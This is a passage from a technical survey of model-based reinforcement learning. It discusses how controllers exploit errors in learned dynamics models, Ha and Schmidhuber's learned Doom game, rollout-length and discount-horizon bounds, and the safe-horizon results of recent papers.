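Refitting the model after each trial, as both systems did, tends to correct the optimistic errors that the controller acts on. Abbeel and Ng (2005) proved a version of this in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, a teacher first demonstrates the task. The program then fits a model to all the data so far, finds the best controller for that model, and tests it on the real system. The program stops if the controller does about as well as the teacher; otherwise it adds the failed trials to the data and repeats.

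The argument goes as follows:

1. With enough demonstrations, the model accurately predicts the teacher's performance, and it continues to do so as more data come in.
2. The planner could have chosen the teacher's own behavior, so the controller it does choose must look at least as good in the model.
3. If that controller does much worse than the teacher in reality, the model must have overrated it.
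4. The model can overrate a controller by that much only if it is inaccurate about situations that the controller visits fairly often. The failed trials therefore contain data on those situations.
5. Such corrections can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate everywhere that matters.

The program never explores on purpose. Abbeel and Ng wanted to avoid exploration because they worked with autonomous helicopters, and their first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

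The fifth step assumes that one of the available models is correct. Abbeel and Ng prove their result for tables of transition probabilities and for systems that are linear in known features. The first example violates the fifth step's assumption because it uses a straight line to model a payoff that is actually a curve. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) asked what retraining can guarantee if every available model is wrong to some degree.

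They start with a program that collects one batch of data, fits a model and plans once. Let J(π) be the real expected cost of a controller π. If π̂ is the controller that the program finds and π′ is any other, then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½ · (c(π̂) + c(π′)) · H · ε_model

Here ε_plan is how far the planner falls short of π′ inside the model, and ε_model is the model's average error on the distribution the data came from. H depends on the range of costs and grows with the square of the effective horizon. c(π) measures how badly the data match the controller's behavior. It is the largest ratio between how often π visits a state-action pair and how often that pair occurs in the data. If a controller spends 20% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, c(π) is at least 200.

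The quantity c(π̂) is a problem because it is unknown before planning, and planning tends to make it large. Where data are scarce, the model may greatly underestimate the cost, which makes the controller more likely to go there. The bound therefore expresses Atkeson's first mechanism, and Ross and Bagnell show that it is exact in some cases.

Their remedy is to collect data in rounds. Half of each round's data come from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's behavior with some added noise, and half come from running the current controller. The program refits the model to everything collected so far and plans again. The bound then becomes

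J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c(π′) · H · ε_model

with both errors averaged over the rounds. The term c(π̂) is gone because the controller supplies half of every round's data, so it can't visit any situation more than twice as often as that situation occurs in the round. The guarantee applies to the best controller from all the rounds, or to a random mixture of them. The last controller often does equally well, but the theorem does not promise it.

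The remaining quantity, c(π′), depends on the exploration data. The program can compete only with controllers whose situations those data cover, so the data should ideally come from situations that a good controller would encounter. This is a much weaker requirement than covering every state, though trying to cover every state is often the best strategy available to a program that collects a single batch.

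### When no model fits

According to the theorem, either the program finds a good controller or no model in the class has a low error on the combined data. In the second case, retraining can fail, and the remedy is a better class of models. The high error makes this failure visible, whereas a model trained on a single batch can have a low training error and still lead to a bad controller.

After the controller has repeated u = 0 a hundred times, the straight line's typical error on all the data is about 0.11 and still falling, so the training error gives no sign that the controller is stuck.

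Now suppose that half of all new data come from demonstrations of the best action, u = 1. No straight line can fit both these results and those at 0 and 3. When the fitted slope is negative, the controller picks u = 0, and the added results eventually turn the slope positive. The controller then picks u = 3, gets −3, and the slope turns negative again. In the long run it picks u = 3 about 6% of the time and u = 0 otherwise, so it earns slightly less than before. But the typical error on the data now stays near 0.77, which shows that a straight line is the wrong kind of model. If the program can fit a parabola instead, it finds u = 1 as soon as it has data from three different actions.

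The demonstrations have to continue, or at least keep their share of the data. Ross and Bagnell point out that if they become a small fraction of the total, a limited model will become less accurate on them as it fits the controller's own behavior, and the controller can converge to mediocre performance. They saw this in a simulated helicopter with a 21-dimensional state and four controls, where Abbeel and Ng's method, which uses the expert only in the first round, improved the hovering controller at first and then plateaued.

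Ross and Bagnell's method hovered the helicopter well with each of three exploration distributions, including when a delay in the controls meant no model in the class could be correct. Planning from a single distribution did well with only one of the three. Their method eventually hovered better than the expert, whose controller came from the true equations, linearized around the hovering state. Random forces kept pushing the helicopter away from that state, where the learned model was more accurate than the linearized equations.

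Besides using a better class of models, a robot can deal with structural error by learning directly from the task. In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) added a component that did this on the pendulum task without using the model. They found that it helped compensate for both errors in the model's structure and slow model learning. As in Jordan and Rumelhart's method, the final correction then comes from real outcomes.

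Retraining still requires running controllers whose performance the model may have overestimated. The helicopter needed 50 to 100 rounds of data for each maneuver. While training it to hover, Ross and Bagnell ended any flight that strayed too far from the hovering state, because a real helicopter would have had to recover from that point.

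## Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018: an agent trained inside a learned video game

A controller that trains only inside its model can't do real damage while it learns, but it also can't learn from real failures. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent this way to play a video game, using the real game only to record random play and to test the finished agent. Their best agent survived about five times as long as random play. In early experiments, however, the agent found a way to stop the model's monsters from shooting, which no player can do in the real game.

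### The game and its model

The game is Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooter Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average reward over 100 consecutive episodes is above 750.

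Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained two networks on them. The first, a variational autoencoder, compresses each 64 × 64 pixel frame into a code of 64 numbers, from which it can roughly redraw the frame. The second, a recurrent network, predicts the next code from the current code, the action and its memory of earlier steps. It also predicts the probability that the player dies in the next frame.

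Schmidhuber's model of 1990 could only predict an average outcome, but the 2018 network predicts a distribution. For each of the 64 numbers in the next code, it outputs five normal distributions and a probability for each one. The program picks one of the five according to these probabilities and draws a value from it. The network can therefore represent a monster firing and a monster not firing as separate possibilities instead of averaging them.

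The program turns the network into a game by feeding each sampled code back in as the next input and ending the episode when the predicted probability of death exceeds 50%. The controller receives no images. Its 1,088 inputs are the 64 numbers of the code and the 1,024 numbers in the recurrent network's memory. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and squashes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The lowest third of the range means left, the middle third means stay and the highest third means right.

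An evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES finds the 1,088 weights. It draws 64 sets of weights at random, scores each by its average survival time over 16 rollouts in the model, shifts the distribution toward the best sets and draws again. Ha reports in *world models experiments* (2018), his instructions for reproducing the work, that 200 such rounds took four to five hours on a 64-core machine. A similar number took around three days in a car-racing game, where he trained the controller in the real environment. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows the appeal of training in a model.

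### Fireballs that vanish

In some rollouts, the early agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. In others, its movements extinguished a fireball as it began to form. CMA-ES doesn't use the model's derivatives, so wrong derivatives can't explain this behavior. The search tried many controllers and kept those that survived longest in the model.

A small error is enough to cause this. Suppose the model gives a fireball a 1% chance of vanishing at each step if the player stands still and a 10% chance if the player shuffles back and forth. After twenty steps, 82% of the fireballs remain if the player stands still, but only 12% if the player shuffles. The model would still be right about most individual steps, and its average error on random play could be low. But evolution would favor shuffling, because it would look like an excellent defense inside the model.

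Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the exploit. The first is that the model only approximates the game. It could not even keep track of the number of monsters in the room. They say the controller usually fails because it visits states far from the training data. Random play lasts only about 210 steps on average, so a controller that survives much longer probably reaches situations that the recorded episodes rarely contain.

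The second reason is that the controller reads the model's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to all the internal states of the game engine. In the learned game, a fireball is only a pattern of numbers in the code and the memory. The controller receives that pattern as input and its actions help determine the next one, so it can learn which movements push the memory toward states without fireballs. In the real game, the network still updates its memory, but it receives codes of real frames, and the controller's movements can't remove a fireball from those.

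Hiding the memory from the controller would remove information about what is likely to happen next, which helps a controller even when it isn't exploiting the model's errors. In the car-racing game, a controller that saw only the codes scored 632 on average and wobbled around corners, while one that also saw the memory scored 906. Giving the code-only controller an extra layer raised its score to 788. Ha and Schmidhuber did not report the same comparison for Doom, so it is unclear how much each of their two reasons contributes to the exploit.

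The rule for ending episodes may be another weak point. A controller that keeps the predicted probability of death at 40% for ten steps always survives under the 50% cutoff. If the program drew the outcome at random using the predicted probability, the same controller would survive all ten steps less than 1% of the time. Ha and Schmidhuber chose the cutoff because it was more stable, and there is no evidence that their agents exploited it. *Dropout's Dream Land* (Wellmer and Kwok, 2021), a follow-up on the same two games, drew the outcome at random instead.

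### Making the learned game less predictable

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness to the model while the controller trained, using a *temperature*, τ, to control the amount. In the usual scheme for networks of this kind, the program raises the probability of each normal distribution to the power 1/τ, rescales the results to add up to 1, and multiplies the width of each distribution by √τ. At τ = 1 the model's predictions are unchanged. Lower values favor the most likely outcome, and higher values make unlikely outcomes more probable.

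For example, suppose a monster has a 1% chance of firing at each step, so it fires about once every 100 steps. At τ = 1.15 it fires about once every 55 steps, and at τ = 1.30 about once every 35. At τ = 0.50 it fires about once every 9,800 steps, longer than four full episodes. At τ = 0.10 it practically never fires. The real network has no single variable for firing, because the program samples each of the 64 numbers separately, but the effect is similar.

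Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested them over 100 episodes of the real game. The numbers after the ± signs show how much the scores varied.

| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Predicted minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
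| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier score on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

Choosing among these agents by predicted score would select the one trained at τ = 0.10, which did worst in the real game. The agent that did best in the real game, trained at τ = 1.15, scored higher there than in its model. A close match between predicted and real scores doesn't reliably identify the best agent either. The agent trained at τ = 1.30 had the closest match but survived about 340 fewer steps in the real game than the best agent.

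The best agent's scores had a standard deviation of 556, so it must have died early in many episodes and lasted far beyond its average in others. The agent trained at τ = 1.30 was much more consistent, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe its strategy as less risky, but its average passed the threshold of 750 by only three steps. They also say the agent trained at τ = 0.10 did worse than random play, but the difference of 17 steps is too small to be sure of when scores vary this much.

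Averaging over 100 episodes reduces the uncertainty in each score to about 50 to 60 steps for the agents trained at temperatures of 1.00 and 1.15, so the 224-step difference between their averages is probably real. But Ha and Schmidhuber appear to have trained only one agent per temperature, and another training run at the same temperature might have turned out differently. Ha's released code uses a temperature of 1.25, and he reports that its agent should average over 900 steps, so a fairly wide range of temperatures may work.

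### A model in which nothing happens

The agents trained at low temperatures failed for a different reason than the agent that extinguished fireballs. At τ = 0.10, the monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute this to *mode collapse*: the model never switches to the outcomes in which fireballs form. Nearly every controller then survives to the end, so evolution has almost nothing to select for. This would explain why the resulting agent did about as well as random play.

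*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model *trivial* in the extreme case where all policies have the same value in it. A trivial model can't be exploited in the paper's sense, because it doesn't rank policies and so can't reverse their real order. The vanishing fireballs do count as exploitation, because an agent that extinguishes fireballs lives longer in the model than one that dodges them, but dies sooner in the real game.

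The jump from 196 steps at τ = 0.50 to 868 at τ = 1.00 is probably mostly due to the monsters firing again. The comparison between 1.00 and 1.15 is more relevant to the exploit, because the monsters fire at both temperatures. The extra noise at 1.15 took the agent's score in the real game from 277 steps below its score in the learned game to 174 steps above it. The noise may have made the exploit less reliable, but it also made the learned game harder, and practice in a harder game could improve an agent's dodging even if no exploit existed. Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often fireballs vanished at each temperature, which would help decide between these explanations.

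### What noise can and can't fix

Noise works best against an exploit that depends on precise control of the model. If the agent has to steer the memory through a particular sequence of states, a random disturbance at any step can ruin the exploit. Avoiding fireballs requires less precision and still works when they move erratically.

It also helps that the reward in Take Cover is survival. A random fireball can end an episode early, but luck can't revive a dead player, so randomness mostly lowers the predicted return. Schneider's cautious planner benefited from a similar asymmetry, because the penalty for dropping the pole far exceeded what a good run could gain. In a game where a lucky accident earned a large reward, a higher temperature could raise the predicted return instead.

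Raising the temperature leaves some errors in place. If the model always lets the player walk through a wall, the player can still do so when the fireballs move erratically. Temperature rescales the randomness that the network has learned to predict, although Ha and Schmidhuber describe it as controlling model uncertainty. It therefore doesn't add extra noise where the data are scarce. If the network predicts a narrow but wrong distribution for an unfamiliar situation, a modest increase in temperature leaves it narrow.

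Wellmer and Kwok point out that earlier agents of this kind had trained in only one learned environment. Their method uses dropout, which switches off a new random selection of the recurrent network's units at every step while the controller trains. The controller faces slightly different dynamics each time, so an exploit has to work in many versions of the model. They found that dropout also has to be used when training the model, because otherwise the altered networks may no longer represent the same task. They report better transfer to the real games than with the baseline methods they tested.

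The temperature, τ, is also hard to choose. The agent learns nothing useful if it is too low, and the learned game becomes too hard to learn from if it is too high. Ha and Schmidhuber tune τ using scores from the real game, which is easy with Doom because a test takes only a few minutes of computing. Someone who wanted to avoid real trials altogether would need another way to choose it.

### Going back for more data

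Random play was enough for these two games, but Ha and Schmidhuber expect it to fail in harder ones, where an agent has to play well to reach most of the environment. *World Models*, the longer version of their paper, proposes a loop for those games like Schneider's and Atkeson's, which retrains the model on recordings of the current controller and then trains the controller inside it again. They ran only one round in their experiments. More rounds would probably have corrected the vanishing fireballs, though each new controller might have found another exploit.

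In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018) train an ensemble of models and adapt the policy separately to each one. Each adapted policy tends to exploit the flaws of its own model, so running all of them in the real environment gathers data where the models are wrong.

Ha and Schmidhuber also suggest rewarding the controller in the real environment for finding situations that the model predicts badly, as Schmidhuber had done in 1990. Alternatively, they suggest rewarding it when the model improves, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 as a remedy for controllers attracted to pure randomness.

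In the proposed loop, the model also learns to predict the controller's actions. Once the controller can walk, for instance, the model would learn to imitate its walking, and the small controller could then be trained mainly to choose where to go. The model would have more to learn, and Ha and Schmidhuber worry that a network of its size may forget earlier recordings as more are added.

### How "model exploitation" got its name

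*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes a short history of the term "model exploitation" and finds no single origin for it. By its account, researchers first used names such as "model bias" and "compounding error" for ideas from control theory. Around 2018 they began to describe policies as exploiting the regions where a model is uncertain. The fixed phrase "model exploitation" followed Ha and Schmidhuber's paper and *When to Trust Your Model*. The history also cites Schneider's 1996 paper as an earlier example of this use of "exploit".

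The reference to Schneider is mistaken. In his title, which begins *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates*, the designer is the one exploiting the model's estimates of its own uncertainty. Schneider does describe the failure, in which the planner relied on the model and dropped the pole, but he doesn't call it exploitation. Atkeson's remark a year later that planning seeks out modeling error is closer to the modern idea, though he used a different verb.

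Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues clearly describe the problem in its modern sense in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), where they write that a learned policy "tends to exploit regions where insufficient data is available", though they still call this model bias. They also write that the usual protections against overfitting, such as regularization and cross-validation, are not enough to prevent it. Clavera and colleagues likewise describe policies exploiting inaccuracies and keep the older name.

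Ha and Schmidhuber use the verb "exploit" in two senses. Their controller exploits the model's imperfections, and it also exploits the model's internal representations, meaning that it makes good use of them. Reinforcement learning already had a third sense, used by Thrun and Möller, in which exploitation is the opposite of exploration. Ha and Schmidhuber don't use the phrase "model exploitation", but they do write of a trade-off between realism and "exploitability".

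*When to Trust Your Model* (2019) uses the full phrase, in one place still in quotation marks. It attributes the concern to several recent papers, including Kurutach et al. and Clavera et al., and doesn't cite Ha and Schmidhuber. Their paper gave the problem its most memorable example, but the phrase seems to have reached *When to Trust Your Model* through research on simulated robots.

The term spread quickly after that. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* used it in a section heading in 2020, as did *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* in 2021. Papers from 2026 still differ on whom to credit. *Dream-MPC* cites Clavera and colleagues, while *RENEW* cites Ha and Schmidhuber together with *When to Trust Your Model*. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) treats "model exploitation" as the standard name for an agent's use of inaccuracies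 in its dynamics model.

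## Limiting how far the model is trusted: short rollouts and short horizons

Ha and Schmidhuber trained their controllers on rollouts of up to 2,100 steps. A designer can limit the effect of model errors by running the model for only a few steps at a time. Researchers often call this a short horizon, but they use the same phrase for two other measures, and not all three make the controller give less weight to the future.

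### Three meanings of a short horizon

The first is a short rollout with a learned value function at the end. The program runs the model for k steps and adds an estimate of everything that would follow:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

Here V(sₖ) is the estimated value of the last predicted state. Even a three-step rollout can steer the controller toward a reward 50 steps away, as long as V is higher for states closer to that reward.

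A smaller discount factor makes the controller short-sighted because it gives distant rewards less weight. A reward 50 steps away keeps 61% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 0.5% at γ = 0.9.

Thrun and colleagues' planner replans after every real step, which changes neither the rollout nor the objective. Errors about the robot's current state no longer accumulate, but each new plan still relies on the model's predictions all the way to its end. If the model wrongly predicts a gap in a wall, the planner will steer the robot toward that gap again after every step.

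Short rollouts shift much of the trust from the model to the value function V. An error in V is weighted by γᵏ in the total, where k is the rollout length. At γ = 0.99, that weight is 97% for a three-step rollout and 86% for a fifteen-step one. A planner that searches for the highest total will therefore favor final states that V overestimates, exploiting errors in V as it would exploit errors in the model.

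The value function V can also inherit the model's errors, as the values in Sutton's Dyna did. Values trained only on the model's one-step predictions contain its errors over the whole effective horizon, even when the rollouts are short. Starting the rollouts from real states still helps, because it keeps the model's inputs close to its training data.

### How one-step errors add up

How fast a rollout drifts from reality depends on the system as well as the model. Suppose the model adds a new error of 0.01 to a predicted position at every step, always in the same direction. If the system carries earlier errors forward unchanged, the rollout is off by 0.2 after 20 steps. If the system multiplies earlier errors by 1.2 at each step, as can happen with a falling pole, the rollout is off by 1.87 after 20 steps. If the system shrinks earlier errors to 80% of their size at each step, the total error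 never exceeds 0.05.

For models that predict probabilities, the usual measure of error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to any set of outcomes. If δ is the maximum of this distance over all states and actions, we can think of the rollout and reality as diverging with a probability of at most δ at each step. The probability that they have diverged after t steps is then at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, which is never more than tδ. With δ = 0.01, the probability is at most about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100.

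The *simulation lemma* turns this into a limit on returns. In words, if a model's one-step predictions are close to the truth for every state and action, then the predicted return of every policy is close to its actual return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). In lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson gives it as an exact equation:

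Q^π − Q̂^π = γ(I − γP̂^π)⁻¹(P − P̂)V^π

Q^π is the actual return from taking a given action in a given state and following policy π afterward, and Q̂^π is the model's estimate of it. P and P̂ are the real and predicted transition probabilities, and V^π is the actual value of each state under π. The factor (P − P̂)V^π measures how much the error in a single prediction changes the expected value, so confusing two states of equal value adds no error. The inverse equals the sum I + γP̂^π + (γP̂^π)² + …, which adds up these errors along the model's rollout and discounts the later ones.

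If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the effective horizon is h, no state has a value above h. A single wrong prediction can shift the expected value by at most δh, and adding up the discounted errors gives a gap of at most h(h − 1)δ. The bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a longer horizon allows more errors and each error can lose more reward.

The simple bound soon becomes useless. With h = 100 and δ = 0.05, it allows an error of 495, although no return can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024) make the same criticism of the original lemma in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* and prove the tightest possible version. For known rewards, it divides the simple bound by 1 + (h − 1)δ, reducing 495 to 83. In the worst case, the environment can enter a state that the model doesn't predict and that yields no further reward, so later errors can't lower the return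 any more.

### Planning for less than the real horizon

With an accurate model, planning with a smaller discount factor reduces computation but usually lowers performance somewhat. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that a smaller discount factor can improve performance when the model is learned from little data. Their planner finds the best policy for the learned model under a reduced discount factor. They then evaluate that policy in the true environment, using the task's own discount factor.

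They tested this on 1,000 random tasks, each with 10 states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Each action led to one of five possible next states. Each data set contained 5 to 50 recordings of ten random steps, so the smallest had 50 transitions to cover 20 combinations of state and action. They drew 1,000 data sets for every task and amount of data. On average, the best discount factor for planning was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. The same trend appeared in almost every individual task.

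Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. They count the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 there is normally only one, which takes the highest immediate reward in each state. The number never falls as γ rises, and for γ close enough to 1 it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in tasks of this size. A planner with a smaller γ chooses among fewer policies, so fewer of them can look best because the model errs in their favor. The optimizer's curse also weakens with fewer options for this reason. Lowering γ is similar to regularization in supervised learning, which keeps a network from fitting the noise in its data.

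Their bound on the lost return has two parts. If h is the planner's effective horizon and h* the task's, the bound is

(h* − h) · R + 2h² · R · √(log(2SAN/p) / 2n)

where R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of samples for each action in each state. It holds with probability at least 1 − p. The first part is the price of ignoring late rewards, and the second is the price of trusting the fitted model. Reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.6 cuts h from 100 to 2.5, which divides h² by 1,600. But it also raises the first part from 0 to 97.5 times the largest reward, when the best conceivable return is only 100 times that reward. These worst cases are far too pessimistic for choosing a horizon, though they do explain why the best one often lies in between and grows with the data.

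Jiang and colleagues tried choosing γ by cross-validation. They fit one model to two thirds of the data, planned in it with each candidate γ, and scored the resulting policies in a second model fit to the remaining third. With scores averaged over three such splits, the method came close to the best fixed γ at every amount of data. They warn that the scores are biased when data are scarce, because returns depend nonlinearly on the transition probabilities.

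Random tasks like these probably favor short horizons. Every action can send the agent to any of half the states, so after a few steps its earlier choices hardly matter. A maze with a single distant reward is much harder for a short-sighted planner. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, a later paper by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, identifies several features of a task that limit the loss from shallow planning when the model is accurate. Some depend only on the rewards and some only on the dynamics.

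### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* kept the task's discount factor and shortened the rollouts. Many earlier methods began every rollout where the task begins, so they needed long rollouts to reach its later parts. Because errors compounded over such rollouts, their designers tested them on shortened versions of the standard tasks. The method in *When to Trust Your Model*, called model-based policy optimization or MBPO, instead branches off from states that the robot has really visited:

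1. The controller takes one step in the real environment, and the program stores the result.
2. The program draws 400 stored states at random and runs the model for k steps from each, with the current controller choosing the actions.
3. It updates the controller and its value function on the predicted transitions, 20 to 40 times for each real step.

The program refits the model after every 1,000 real steps. Dyna's one-step imagined transitions are rollouts of length k = 1. Rollouts start from stored states, some of which come from the end of a 1,000-step task, so even a one-step rollout can give the controller practice there.

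The paper derives a lower limit on the actual return. After some algebra, it reads

actual return ≥ predicted return − 2R · (h² · γᵏ · ε_π + h · k · ε_m)

where ε_π measures how much the controller's choices have changed since the data came in, and ε_m is the model's average one-step error in the states that the current controller visits. The first term is there because the stored states reflect older behavior, and longer rollouts reduce it. The second term adds up the model's errors and grows with every step.

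Extending the rollouts from k to k + 1 steps lowers the first term by h · γᵏ · ε_π and raises the second by h · ε_m. Even a one-step rollout is therefore worthwhile only if the model's error, ε_m, is smaller than the change in the controller, ε_π. If ε_m is half of ε_π and γ is 0.99, the best rollout length is 69 steps.

The difficulty is that nobody knows ε_m for a new controller before it has run. An earlier version of the bound used the error on the old data plus 2ε_π, which allows for a model that is hopeless on any new behavior. Each step of the model then costs at least 2h · ε_π and gains at most h · ε_π, so the best choice is never to use the model. To see whether this was too pessimistic, the researchers trained a model on one controller's data, went on improving the controller, and measured the model's error without retraining it. The error rose as the controller changed, but it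 rose more slowly for models with more data. This justifies using the model for some steps, but the bound did not supply the lengths in the experiments:

| Simulated robot | Rollout length k |
|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, inverted pendulum, two-legged walker | 1 |
| One-legged hopper | 1, rising to 15 between 20,000 and 100,000 real steps |
| Four-legged ant | 1, rising to 25 between 20,000 and 100,000 real steps |
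| Humanoid | 1, rising to 25 between 20,000 and 300,000 real steps |

With the model, the ant performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm did without it after 3 million. On the hopper, fixing rollouts at one step kept much of the benefit of lengthening them during training. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and predictions over 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

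These comparisons show that long rollouts hurt, but not that exploitation was the reason. Inaccuracy alone could also slow learning by giving the controller practice in situations that never occur. The paper attributes the good match between predicted and actual returns on the hopper to short rollouts, but it doesn't report the same check for a controller trained on long ones. All the models were also ensembles of seven networks, which may have prevented some exploitation. Where predicted and actual returns differed, the predictions tended to be too low.

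### What agents do now

Short rollouts with a value function at the end have since become standard, and the three agents that *Dream-MPC* builds on use them in different ways. TD-MPC2 (2024) plans three steps ahead. At every real step it refines 512 candidate action sequences over six rounds, scores them by their predicted rewards plus the value of the last state, and carries out one action. BMPC (2025) uses the same planner and trains a policy network to imitate it. BMPC's value function learns from one-step predictions to keep compounding errors small. Dreamer normally acts without a planner and trains its controller on 15-step rollouts that, as in MBPO, branch off from recorded experience.

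Models have improved a great deal since 2019, but Zidan and colleagues still list compounding prediction errors among the main challenges. *Dream-MPC* tested different planning horizons in trained BMPC agents and found that longer ones could reduce performance on some tasks. The paper suggests that the model may be inaccurate beyond the length used in its training. In a separate pendulum test, the planner's gradients became much noisier at longer horizons in the learned model than in the simulator.

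With such short rollouts, errors in the value function matter more. *Dream-MPC* examined these errors on a simulated dog-running task with 38 control inputs. TD-MPC2's value function overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them later. One proposed cause is that the training data come from the planner's actions, while the value function is supposed to describe a policy network that acts differently. In tests with a version of BMPC, episodes with larger value errors tended to have lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.66 under the usual planner. The value errors may have made the planner choose worse actions, or unfamiliar states may have caused both the errors and the low returns.

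Pessimistic errors also occurred. *Dream-MPC* took a value function from an agent that had trained without a planner and applied it to the episodes of a much better controller. The value function gave nearly the same low estimate for every episode, probably because the agent had never seen such good behavior.

*Dream-MPC*'s own planner starts from a few rollouts of the policy network and improves them using the model's derivatives. The paper's small gap between predicted and actual returns comes from one task, the two-link pendulum, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. *Dream-MPC* attributes the small gap to the short horizon and the replanning. Both explanations are plausible, but the test can't confirm either one because it didn't include a longer horizon or a controller that followed a plan without revising it. The controller also did poorly on this task, averaging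 147 points out of a possible 1,000, and a controller that had mastered the task might rely on different predictions.

### A safe horizon

The simulation lemma bounds the error in the return for a given horizon. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, instead finds how long a horizon a given model error allows. Its basic definition of exploitability counts any reversal in the ranking of two policies, however slight, so almost any imperfect model is exploitable. The paper therefore introduces a tolerance ε. A model is *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, one is better by more than ε in the real environment and the other is better by more than ε in the model.

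For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper defines the *safe horizon* as

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

and proves that the model is not ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is at most H. With ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of δ = 0.01 then gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and δ = 0.0001 gives 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold.

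To prove this, suppose the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, and both the true and the predicted gaps between their returns exceed ε. The model's errors on the two returns then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. The tight simulation lemma bounds each error, and H is the horizon at which that bound equals ε.

A small example shows that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. A machine earns 1 per step while it runs. One button is safe, and the other has a 0.01 chance of permanently breaking the machine each time it is pressed. The model has the two buttons swapped. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the safe button is worth 11 and always pressing the risky one is worth 10, but the model predicts the opposite. It undervalues the safe choice by 1 and overvalues the risky one by 1, and a longer horizon would make both errors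 larger.

H grows slowly partly because the tolerance is fixed. An ε of 1 is 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11, but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the largest return, the same formula gives horizons of about 12 and 1,112.

Most models are less exploitable than the guarantee allows. The paper compares several three-state models at an effective horizon of 10. For one with δ = 0.14, the theorem allows reversals of up to 5.58, but the model ranks all the policies in the comparison correctly. Another has δ = 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, while a third has a smaller δ of 0.64 but a largest reversal of 4.35. So δ alone is a poor guide to how exploitable a particular model is.

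The largest error over all states and actions is also hard to measure for a neural network, since it includes states and actions that nobody has tried. A test set gives an average over recorded situations. Checking more situations can only raise the estimate of the maximum, so it cannot prove that the maximum is low. Each check also requires the real probabilities of the next state, but a robot with continuous joint angles usually observes only one outcome from each exact state.

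Total variation distance is a strict measure for such a robot. If both the model and the robot are deterministic, a prediction that is off by a tenth of a millimeter counts as completely wrong, with a distance of 1. The safe horizon for ε = 1 is then two steps, even if the error is harmless. The theorem covers only finite numbers of states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous ones to future work.

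Shortening the horizon to satisfy the theorem also changes what the theorem guarantees. Suppose the task has an effective horizon of 100 and the planner uses 11. Policies will then rank the same in the model as in the environment, within the tolerance, over the shorter horizon, but the policies that rank highest may still be poor for the task.

### When the reward comes late

Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 1 immediately or walk 30 steps to a reward of 10. At γ = 0.99 the distant reward is worth 7.4, so the robot walks. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.42, so the robot takes the small reward, and would do so even with a perfect model. More data can't correct this choice unless the designer also raises γ, which the results of Jiang and colleagues support.

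Planning too few steps ahead can also hurt performance when a policy network supplies the starting plan. *Dream-MPC* compared Dreamer with an earlier method that adjusts Dreamer's actions by planning a single step ahead. The adjusted actions scored lower on three of four tasks, but only one difference was large (591 against 751 on the cheetah-running task). *Dream-MPC* attributes the lower scores to short-sighted optimization. Its own method planned 15 steps ahead and scored 836 on the cheetah task, but it also differed from the earlier method in other ways.

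A value function can make up for short rollouts only after its estimates reflect the distant reward. If the robot has never reached that reward, a three-step rollout from any state it has recorded may not reach it either, and V has not been trained to assign higher values to the states on the way there. The robot then has to find the reward by exploring the real environment.

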